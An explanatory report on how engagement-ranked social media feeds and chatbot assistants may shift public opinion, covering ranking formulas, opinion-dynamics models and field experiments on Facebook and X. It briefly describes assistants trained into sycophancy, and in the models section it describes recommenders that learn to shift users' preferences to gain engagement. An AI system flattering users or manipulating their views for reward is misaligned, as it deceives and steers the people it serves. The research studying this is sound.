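# How engagement-optimised recommenders and conversational AI assistants affect public opinion over time

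## How recommenders and assistants work, and how opinion change is measured

A recommender system is software that selects and orders existing items for each user, such as posts, videos or articles made by other people. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn and X (formerly Twitter). Most of these feeds are engagement-optimised, which means they rank items by how likely the user is to click, like, reply, share or keep watching. An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that writes new text in reply to a user's request. It is built on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from huge amounts of existing text.

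Critics of social media have long claimed that engagement ranking has shifted people's political opinions or polarised them. A newer claim is that assistants could gradually do the same, through small influences that add up over months or years of use. Here, "opinion drift" means such a slow, cumulative change in a population's opinions. Both claims are causal, so they are true only if opinions change differently from how they would have with another kind of feed or with no assistant. The first claim is about one way of ordering posts, not social media as a whole.

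### How a feed chooses what to show

A feed starts with far more posts than anyone could read. Facebook collects posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, drops those that break its rules, and uses a lightweight model to cut the rest to about 500, according to Meta's public description, *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026). Instagram's late-stage ranking scores a few hundred candidates per request (*Baseline and Incremental*, 2026). X gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and shows 35 of them. The figure of 35 comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X published in August 2026.

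For each remaining candidate, the system estimates how the user would react. Meta uses over 100 prediction models for Facebook's feed. One estimates the chance that the user will comment, another how long the user will watch a video, and another how likely friends are to comment if the user shares the post. The models base their estimates mostly on how similar users reacted to similar posts in the past. According to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million of them. The predictions are still rough. On most platforms, the essay notes, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.

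The feed needs a single order, so the system has to turn all these predictions into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum, which *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) writes as

$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user will take action $k$, such as liking or replying, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that action. X describes its final score this way, and *From Features to Transformers* (2025) describes a LinkedIn model that adds up predicted likes, comments, shares, votes, clicks and long views in the same way.

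Suppose a user could see either a friend's holiday photo or an angry post about a fuel tax. The posts and probabilities below are invented, but the weights are three of the roughly sixty in X's August 2026 code.

| Predicted action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Tax post: probability | Tax post: points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.0200 | 1% | 0.0050 |
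| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.0100 | 1% | 0.0500 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.0023 | 0.005% | −0.0117 |
| Score | | | 0.0277 | | 0.0433 |

The tax post ranks above the photo because of its predicted replies, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. The formula gives grateful and furious replies the same weight. If the predicted chance of a report were three times as high, at 0.015%, the tax post would score 0.0199 and rank below the photo.

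Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. The formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received, so people who claimed that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) misread the weights. Reports are very rare, so they need a large weight to have any influence.

Platforms then adjust the sum. X multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75, which would lower the tax post's score to 0.0325, still above the photo's. It also lowers the score of each post after the first by the same author. Facebook mixes types of content and reduces the reach of posts it considers problematic. It also surveys users about whether a post was "worth your time" and trains models to predict their answers. These platforms are therefore "engagement-optimised" to a degree,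 since predicted engagement is the main part of the score but rarely all of it.

Companies also change their ranking algorithms often. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns X, said its algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. Mick, a user who follows the code releases, writes in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a like rose from 0.5 in August 2026 to 0.708 by December. Older changes are harder to trace because, according to Social Media Today, Twitter left parts out of the ranking code it first released in 2023 and never updated it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that the 2023 version apparently ignored how long a user would pause over a post, whereas the August 2026 code gives points for each predicted second. An experiment on "the algorithm" therefore tests only one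 version of it, so the date of the experiment matters.

The system logs what users do with the feed, and the company uses those records to retrain the prediction models. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system learns from people whose behaviour or beliefs it has already influenced. The records cover only posts that the system showed, so they omit how users would have responded to others. People also pay more attention to posts near the top, so a click there is partly a result of the ranking. Engineers try to correct for the effect of position, and they deliberately show some posts whose appeal is still uncertain. X, for instance, can move one little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth place in the feed.

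A chronological feed shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. It is a useful baseline for studying engagement-ranked feeds because it does not rank posts by predicted engagement. Facebook still offers one under its "Following" option. A chronological feed is not neutral, however, since it favours accounts that post often and users who have chosen their sources well.

### How companies build an assistant

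The first stage is pretraining. A company trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text from web pages, books, computer code and other sources. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. It has learned from many political arguments, but it does not yet answer questions in a consistent way.

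The second stage supplies one. The company usually begins by training the model on examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. From these ratings the company trains a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score $r$. A common version assumes that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so if answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model expects about 73% of raters to choose A. Further training pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as. Companies now add other sources of feedback, such as ratings by AI models that apply written principles, and automatic checks on tasks with a right answer.

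The raters' tastes and the company's instructions to them therefore shape how an assistant talks about politics. For example, if raters favour answers that flatter them, training can produce sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user more than the facts warrant.

System prompts and memory also affect the answers once people are using the product. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company, or a business building on its model, places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Either can use it to tell the assistant to stay neutral on elections or adopt a certain tone, and can change it in minutes without retraining the model. Memory is a store of notes from earlier conversations, which the software adds to later ones, so the same model can treat two users differently.

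The model's parameters stay fixed during an ordinary conversation. An assistant can adapt to a user's words within a chat, and across chats through memory, but it learns from the public as a whole only when the company trains a new version. The training data can include conversations, thumbs-up ratings, and web pages that people wrote with an assistant's help.

### What counts as a change of opinion

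People who argue about "polarisation" are often talking about different things. An issue attitude is a person's position on a policy or current event, such as whether to raise fuel tax. Extremity is how far that position lies from the middle of the scale. Partisanship is a person's attachment to a party, including which party they identify with or vote for and how strong the attachment is. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards the other. Diversity of opinion is the range of views held across a whole population.

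The table shows how strongly four invented people agree that the government should raise fuel tax, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It gives their answers before they use a new technology, and three possible sets of answers afterwards.

| | Before | Everyone moves up | The parties move apart | The parties move closer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana (Party A) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
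| Ben (Party A) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Cleo (Party B) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev (Party B) | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Average answer | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gap between party averages | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Average distance from the midpoint | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

When everyone moves up, public opinion shifts by a full point, which could decide a referendum. The parties are still as far apart as before, and average extremity is also unchanged, because Party B's members moved away from the middle while Party A's moved towards it. A study that measured only polarisation would therefore report no effect. When the parties move apart (divergence), the average answer stays at 4, so a study of the average would miss the change. When they move closer (convergence), polarisation falls and the range of opinion narrows. Some people would welcome that as agreement, while others would worry about diversity loss, a shrinking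 range of ideas or opinions across a population, particularly if everyone had drawn on the same source.

Affective polarisation can change even when people's views on policy don't. Survey researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If Ana gives her own party 75 and the other party 40, her gap is 35. If she later lowers the other party to 20, the gap rises to 55, though her policy views may be the same.

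### Effect sizes and kinds of evidence

Studies use different questions and scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out the answers are. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100 with an SD of 25, and those who used a particular feed average 52.5 while a comparison group averages 50. The difference is 2.5 points, or 0.1 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about 54% of it. This is a small change for one person, but across an electorate it can matter in a close vote.

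Whether an effect lasts matters just as much for a claim about drift. An influence of 0.02 SD a month would reach 0.24 SD after a year if every month's effect persisted in full. If half of the accumulated effect faded each month, the total would level off at about 0.04 SD, however long people went on using the system. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases from a single measurement taken straight after exposure.

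Researchers who run experiments on feeds and assistants also have to account for people who ignore their instructions. For example, they might assign 1,000 people to a chronological feed and let another 1,000 keep their usual one. If 600 of the first group use the new feed and become 5 points warmer towards the other party, and nobody else changes, the intention-to-treat effect is 3 points. This is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied, so it measures the effect of trying to change people's feeds. Researchers can estimate the effect on those who complied by dividing by the share who did, which gives 3 / 0.6 = 5 points. This estimate is valid only if the assignment itself had no effect on the other 400.

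Results that show no clear effect also need careful interpretation. An estimate of 0.02 SD with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.07 is consistent with no effect or a real effect of 0.05 SD, but it makes an effect of 0.2 SD very implausible.

Evidence on both technologies comes in four main forms, none of them sufficient alone. A mathematical model can show that a mechanism would produce drift or polarisation under stated assumptions, and which of those assumptions the result depends on, but it cannot show that real people behave that way. A randomised experiment gives the best evidence of cause, because chance alone decides who gets which feed or assistant. Its results hold for the people, period and version tested, and it can miss effects that take years or that reach people outside the experiment, such as politicians who change how they post to suit the ranking. In an audit, researchers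 use test accounts, donated data or published code to examine what a system shows. This can reveal a slant in the output, but not whether anyone changed their mind. Trend data, such as decades of repeated surveys, cover whole populations over the time spans that matter for drift, but elections, recessions and television also moved opinion over those years, and trends alone cannot separate their influence from that of a feed.

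## Mathematical models of a recommender and its users

A model of a recommender needs two rules, one for what the system shows next and one for how users change after seeing it. Ranking by engagement produces opinion drift when two other conditions hold: the most-clicked items lie to one side of what people already think, and people move towards what they see. Most of the disagreement between published models comes from the rule for users. A small change to that rule can make a model predict a modest shift instead of runaway extremism, or reverse its prediction of which kind of feed polarises people most.

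### A worked example

Suppose an opinion lies on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral, and a user starts at 0.2. Users click most on items 0.1 more extreme than they are. The system has learned this, so it always shows such items, and the user moves 5% of the way towards each one:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.05 \times 0.1 = x_t + 0.005$$

After 100 items the opinion has moved from 0.2 to 0.7. The movement slows only near the end of the scale, because no item can be 0.1 more extreme than an opinion above 0.9.

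The direction in which opinions move depends entirely on which items people click most. If people clicked most on items that matched their opinion exactly, nobody's opinion would move. If they clicked most on slightly more moderate items, the same system would draw them towards the middle.

Now suppose that upbringing, friends and experience also pull the user 2% of the way back to the original opinion $x_0$ at each step:

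$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.005 - 0.02\,(x_t - x_0)$$

The further the opinion moves, the stronger this pull becomes. The two forces balance when 0.02 times the shift equals 0.005, so the shift levels off at 0.25 and the user's opinion settles at 0.45.

| Items seen | Shift without anchor | Shift with anchor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 0.250 | 0.159 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.217 |
| 200 | 0.795 | 0.246 |

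The two versions give almost identical results after ten items, although one eventually leads to the end of the scale and the other to a modest change.

The closest published model to the anchored version comes from Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*. A user's new opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion (weight $\alpha$), the current one ($\beta$) and the latest article ($\gamma$). The worked example uses weights of 0.02, 0.93 and 0.05. In the published model, however, every article takes one of the two extreme positions, −1 or +1. The system usually shows the side with the higher click rate so far, and shows the other side with a small probability $\epsilon$. If the positive side wins, the average opinion settles at

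$$\frac{\alpha x_0 + \gamma(1-2\epsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.15 and $\epsilon$ at 0.05, a user who starts at 0.3 settles around 0.6. If early clicks happen to fall mostly on the negative side, the same user can settle around −0.3. Recommending at random more often shrinks the effect but also reduces clicks.

The size of the ranking's effect depends on the comparison. The user has moved 0.3 from the starting point, but a feed that picked sides at random would bring the same user to 0.15, because the two extremes cancel out and dilute the original opinion. Compared with the random feed, the ranking makes a difference of 0.45.

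Anchoring is a reasonable assumption. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) cites extensive empirical support for the Friedkin–Johnsen model of social influence, in which people stay attached to their initial opinions. But the anchor may move over the years. If it moved 0.2% of the way towards the user's current opinion at each step, the drift in the worked example would not level off, but would continue at one-eleventh of the unanchored speed until it neared the end of the scale. A shift that seems to have stopped after a few months might therefore still be growing slowly.

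### Interest that feeds on itself

Without an anchor, drift can also speed up. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled a user's interest $\mu$ in one kind of item. In their simulations it changes by a fixed amount $\delta$ each time the item appears:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\mu_t + \delta & \text{if the user clicks}\\ \mu_t - \delta & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

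The chance of a click rises with interest. At $\mu = 0$ it is 50%, so with a positive $\delta$ the upward and downward steps balance on average. At $\mu = 1$ it is 73%, so interest tends to grow, which makes the next click even more likely. Below zero, interest tends to fall, which makes the next click less likely. Jiang and colleagues proved that if the item keeps appearing, interest eventually goes to plus or minus infinity, which they call degeneracy.

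The result depends on the push getting no weaker as interest moves away from its starting point. In a simpler version of their model, $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$, interest grows exponentially when $k$ is positive and settles at $-b/k$ when $k$ is between −2 and 0. The worked example has $k = 0$ without the anchor and $k = -0.02$ with it. As Jiang and colleagues note, $k$ would never be exactly zero in practice, so drift at a constant speed is a borderline case. Real users' interest would either accelerate or settle, depending on the sign of $k$, which can only be determined from data.

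The choice of algorithm mostly affected how quickly degeneracy developed. In simulations where the user saw five of 100 items at a time, systems that learned from clicks soon narrowed both their recommendations and the user's strongest interests to about five items. Even random recommendations led to degeneracy, though much more slowly. A steady supply of new items could prevent it, because the system then didn't have to keep showing any one item.

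Jiang and colleagues treated every item as unrelated to the others. Real systems infer from one football video that a user may like another. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, therefore described each item by a list of features $x$ and the user by a matching list $u$. The system scores an item as $s = u \cdot x$, converts the score into a predicted chance of a like, and picks items at random with a bias towards high scores. The user's real chance of liking an item is always a little more extreme than the prediction. For an item with a score of 0.5, for example, the system predicts 62%, but a user of medium sensitivity likes it 79% of the time. The system then corrects its estimate:

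$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta_t \sum_x f_t(x)\, g(s_x)\, x$$

Here $f_t(x)$ is the chance of showing item $x$, $g(s_x)$ is the gap between the real and predicted chance of a like, and $\eta_t$ sets the size of the correction. The correction raises the score, but the user's real preference then moves ahead again, so the score never catches up. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, if the items are varied enough, the overall strength of the estimated preferences grows at every step. But they assumed that the user's real preference always stays ahead of the estimate. If users' tastes were fixed, the estimate would catch up and the growth would stop.

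The paper also reports a three-week test on Facebook with about 37,000 users in each group, all of whom had been seeing many videos with borderline nudity. For one group, the company multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. That group saw fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. So narrowing a feed does not always increase engagement. The test did not measure whether users' preferences changed.

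Both models describe users' interest in content, which differs from their opinions on issues. Someone can watch more and more videos about immigration without changing their mind about it.

### Systems that plan ahead

In these models the system responds only to past clicks, and any change in the user is a side effect. A system that maximises clicks over months, however, can get more clicks by changing the user, if some kinds of user click more than others.

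In the worked example, suppose the unanchored user clicks on 40% of the best-matched items at an opinion of 0.2. This rate rises steadily to 60% at 0.7 and stays there. For items 0.3 more extreme than the user, the click rate is 10 percentage points lower, but these items move the user three times as fast. A system that maximises the next click always shows the best-matched items, which are 0.1 away from the user, and gets about 50 clicks from 100 items. A system that plans ahead can show items 0.3 away until the user reaches 0.7, after 34 items, and then return to the best-matched ones, for a total of about 53 clicks.

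Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that companies can create this incentive without meaning to. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. The researchers built a simple game in which one action earns half a point more now, while the other adds a full point to the next round's reward. A learner that maximises only its immediate reward should choose the first, and ordinary learners almost always did. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The learners now often chose the second action, although each still learned only from its immediate reward, because selection favoured copies that had raised their own later rewards.

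Krueger and colleagues repeated this with a simulated news site. Each time the system put a topic at the top, users of that type became more interested in it, and they used the site more or less often depending on how much the topic appealed to them. Selecting among copies of the system made its predictions more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further. Drift was built into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase it. By the same logic, a company that tests several rankers for months and keeps the one with the most engagement may favour rankers that change its users, even if every ranker predicts only the next click.

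In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure induced preference shifts, which are changes in what users want that the recommender itself causes, before a system goes live. The simulated users choose items that suit their current preferences, then adjust those preferences towards what they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers scored each system's recommendations against the preferences users had at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

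| System | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises the next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system got the most engagement, but from items that users would not originally have wanted. The penalty removed most of that effect but reduced engagement somewhat. The short-sighted system also shifted users' preferences, though less, so a ban on long-term planning would not end such shifts.

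In their model, Carroll and colleagues deliberately made users in some regions of the preference scale more predictable, so the planner could gain by shifting users' preferences toward those regions. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of this kind of manipulation happens on real platforms. Their random feed is an imperfect stand-in for having no recommender, because random items also influence people, as the calculation from Rossi and colleagues' model showed.

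### Rankings that many people shape

On a real platform, one person's clicks also affect what others see. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied a list of news articles ordered by popularity. Each click adds to an article's popularity in the rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers:

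$$\Delta p = (1 + \eta h)(1 - \lambda d)$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the reader also "highlights" the article (highlighting stands for liking or sharing), and $d$ is 1 if the ranking belongs to a group other than the reader's own. The platform chooses $\eta$, the reward for highlighting, and $\lambda$, the degree of personalisation.

With $\eta$ at 100, a click with a highlight counts 101 times as much as a plain click. If extreme readers highlight 30% of the articles they open and moderates 10%, an average click from an extreme reader adds 31 points and one from a moderate adds 11. Articles that appeal to extreme readers therefore rise in the ranking, and moderates on the same side open them more often because they are near the top. Under full personalisation, centrists and readers on the other side have no influence on this ranking.

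The result depends on extreme readers highlighting more, a pattern that D'Ignazi and colleagues found in an experiment with human participants. In a second experiment, people who used a ranking with both features read more extreme articles than those whose ranking had neither, and left-wing and right-wing participants diverged more in what they read. This is good evidence that the ranking loop works, but the experiment did not test the features separately or measure whether the reading changed people's opinions.

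Popularity had the opposite effect in simulations by Davidson and Ye, where adding viral videos reduced polarisation. Their users like, dislike or ignore short videos, and the longer they watch a video, the more it influences them. The system favours videos that suit the user's past behaviour, and can also favour ones that are popular with everyone. Populations that began near neutral were more likely to polarise, while those already polarised did not become more so. The two results are compatible because videos popular across the whole population give people something in common, whereas weighting popularity towards the most active members of each camp moves the camps further apart.

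Rankings can also change whom people follow. In Zhao, Sasahara and Chen's *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), 500 simulated users read posts from accounts they follow and from a recommender. They ignore any post more than 0.45 away from their own opinion and move towards the average of the rest:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \alpha \times \text{average of }(\tau - x_i(t))$$

where $\tau$ is the opinion in a post and $\alpha$ is the strength of influence. Users sometimes unfollow an account they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post instead. When the system recommended posts close to the user's opinion, the network tended to split into like-minded groups before opinions diverged. Polarisation came later but was stronger in the end. When the system recommended accounts with shared connections, opinions usually diverged first.

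In this model, "polarisation" means only that opinions within each camp become more alike and fewer people hold views in between. Nobody moves beyond the initial range of opinion, because people only average the views they read, and an average cannot be more extreme than the most extreme of those views.

### When opposing views repel

In the models by Rossi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, an opposing view either draws people towards it or has no effect on them. If strongly opposing posts push people away, showing them the other side can backfire. Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, used three zones. For a reader at $x$ and a post at $\tau$, the push is

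$$F = \begin{cases}\tau - x & \text{if they are less than 0.3 apart}\\ 0 & \text{from 0.3 to 0.9}\\ -0.4\,(\tau - x) & \text{at 0.9 or more}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a reader at 0.6 sees a post at −0.6, and each post has 5% of this effect. If posts always attracted the reader, the reader would move to 0.54. Under the three-zone rule, the reader moves away from the post, to 0.624.

Araújo compared a feed that favours similar views, one that favours controversial views, and a neutral one that ignores opinion. When users could only move towards the opinions they saw, the neutral feed brought separate groups together and the similarity feed kept them apart. When users could also move away from opinions they saw, the neutral feed polarised them most and the similarity feed least. The final variance was 0.98 with the neutral feed, 0.89 with the controversy feed and 0.66 with the similarity feed, where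 1 means that the population has split evenly between the two ends of the scale. Once two equal groups have formed at 0.6 and −0.6, half of what people see in a neutral feed comes from the other group and drives them further out. In the similarity feed the share is below 1%, so Araújo calculates that the groups take about 400 times as long to reach the ends of the scale.

The evidence for repulsion is mixed. Araújo cites a field experiment in which Republicans who saw liberal posts for a month became more conservative, but other field studies found less polarisation or no change, and laboratory experiments found little sign of repulsion. It may occur in some people and on some topics, but it is a weak basis for a general prediction. The model also does not imply that chronological feeds polarise people, because its neutral feed draws on the whole population, while a chronological feed contains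 only accounts that users chose.

### Measurements that would tell the models apart

A rising click rate may mean that the system has learned what users like or that users have become easier to please, and click records alone cannot show which. To find out, researchers need to survey users' opinions repeatedly outside the platform. In the worked example, surveys after 10 items could not detect the anchor, while surveys after 200 would show an unanchored shift three times as large as the anchored one. A follow-up survey after the ranking ends would be even more informative. If the user then saw 100 items that matched their current opinion, the unanchored shift would stay at 0.5, but the anchored one would fall from 0.22 to 0.03.

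Surveys linked to platform logs could show how often people accept what the system offers, and where clicks, replies and shares peak relative to each person's own opinion. The position of that peak sets the direction of drift in the worked example. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) examines why automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach extreme content, while real users mostly reach it by other routes. In its model, users choose according to their own preferences. If most users get little out of extreme items, they skip them, and the system may learn to recommend fewer.

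An experiment could distinguish attraction from repulsion by showing people randomly chosen posts at known distances from their own views and measuring how their opinions change. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, posts beyond a certain distance have no effect, whereas under Araújo's they push opinions further away. The experiment would need to include strongly opposing posts to detect this difference. Tracking both opinions and follows over time would show whether networks split before or after opinions do.

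Planning is harder to detect from outside. X's published formula is a weighted sum of predicted reactions to a single post, but outsiders cannot tell from it how the company chose the weights. If X tested weights for their effect on engagement over months, it could have selected ones that change users. A direct test would randomly assign people to a ranker chosen for immediate clicks or one chosen for engagement over several months, and then compare the two groups' opinions.

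Experiments that switch a whole feed, like those on X and Meta's platforms, measure the combined result of all these processes. An average effect near zero could mean that posts hardly influence anyone, that anchors are strong, or that some people moved towards what they saw while others moved away.

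## Field experiments that switch a platform's ranking on or off

Taking people off an engagement-ranked feed for a few weeks or months had no measurable effect on their political attitudes, either on Meta's platforms in 2020 or on X in 2023. However, putting people onto X's ranked feed made their views on policy and current events more conservative. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Meta studies mostly measured polarisation, which did not change on X either, and because X's ranking may have a lasting effect on which accounts people follow.

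### Meta's experiments in the 2020 election

Joshua Tucker of New York University and Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin led a team of academics who worked with Meta to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. In three experiments, the team changed the feeds of consenting users from late September to late December and surveyed those users before and after the vote.

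Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led two of the experiments. In one, some participants got a chronological feed while the rest kept the usual ranking. The sample included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The chronological feed reduced daily time on the platform by about a fifth. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time there each day than an average monthly user, compared with 37% more for those with the chronological feed, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

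The chronological feed also changed what people saw on Facebook. It contained 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% less uncivil content. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. The share from the other side also fell slightly, while the share from moderate or mixed sources rose. Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly in issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

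The other experiment removed every reshared post from some participants' Facebook feeds. The share of political news fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, because reshares had brought them reliable reporting as well as rumours. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether echo chambers polarise people. The 23,377 participants either kept their usual Facebook feed or got one that ranked down every post from friends, groups and pages that shared their political leaning. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of posts (143 a day) in the usual feed and 36.2% (92 a day) in the altered one. The share of posts from sources with the opposite leaning rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share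 from sources with no clear leaning rose by more.

Seeing fewer like-minded posts did not significantly change any of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight. The largest estimate, 0.056 SD, was in the unexpected direction, as people who saw fewer like-minded posts judged candidates slightly more in line with their ideology.

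These results are precise, but the change in political content was smaller than it sounds because most Facebook posts aren't political. If about 7% of the 51 missing posts were political, as in the median user's feed, participants lost only three or four like-minded political posts a day.

Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. In UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election* (2023), they suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already been around for many years, or that people had plenty of other sources of information. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary in *Nature*, took the results to show the limits of depolarising people by changing their feeds, which is a narrower conclusion than that ranking never influenced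 anyone. Nyhan and colleagues noted that, for ethical reasons, their own study had reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and warned that an increase might have a larger effect.

Some critics also questioned how independent the research was. Meta could not block publication, and it could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who evaluated the collaboration as its rapporteur, called the studies rigorous and transparent. But according to Iyer, he also said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence.

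### Emergency changes during the experiment

A more specific criticism is that the ranked feed used for comparison in the chronological-feed experiment may have contained less untrustworthy news than Facebook's normal feed. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the original paper did not report these changes. In a separate set of Meta data, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% between election day and March.

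Untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6% of the ranked feed and 4.4% of the chronological one, a 69% increase. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, a rough calculation puts the normal algorithm's share at about 3.4%. The chronological feed would still have contained about 28% more untrustworthy content, rather than 69% more.

The true correction could be smaller, because the drop in untrustworthy views began only on election day, when the experiment had been running for almost six weeks. It could also be larger, because a surge in false claims after the election may have hidden part of the changes' effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from a source with at least two reports for misinformation.

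Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that another ranking system might have produced different results. This is a fair warning about generalising, but it doesn't answer the objection that the ranking changed during the experiment.

The criticism is less damaging to the null result on attitudes. The emergency changes may have made the ranked feed less inflammatory than usual, which would have reduced the contrast between the two groups and made any effect harder to detect. The same concern applies to Nyhan and colleagues' study, which ran on the same dates and measured attitudes only after the election. But Bagchi and colleagues had no data on attitudes, so this effect on the results is only a possibility.

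### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments all started with people who were used to a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that turning an algorithm off had no effect because its earlier influence persisted, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*. They therefore tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

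The researchers did not need X's cooperation, because X let every user choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023 it randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and promised to pay them for staying on it. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore compare four groups, defined by the feed people had used before and the feed they were assigned.

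| Answer in the final survey | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Republican priorities here means issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Volodymyr Zelensky is the president of Ukraine.

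People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed gave more conservative answers than those who stayed on the chronological feed. The difference was 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combines every question about policy and current events. By topic, it was 0.11 SD for policy priorities, 0.08 SD for the Trump investigations and 0.12 SD for the war in Ukraine. Engagement with X also rose by 0.14 SD.

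Switching the algorithm off did not undo any of this. The estimated effect on the index was 0.02 SD, in the conservative direction, and the published p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. An effect equal and opposite to that of switching the algorithm on would have been −0.12 SD, well outside that interval. So the asymmetry is not just due to one result narrowly reaching statistical significance and the other narrowly missing it.

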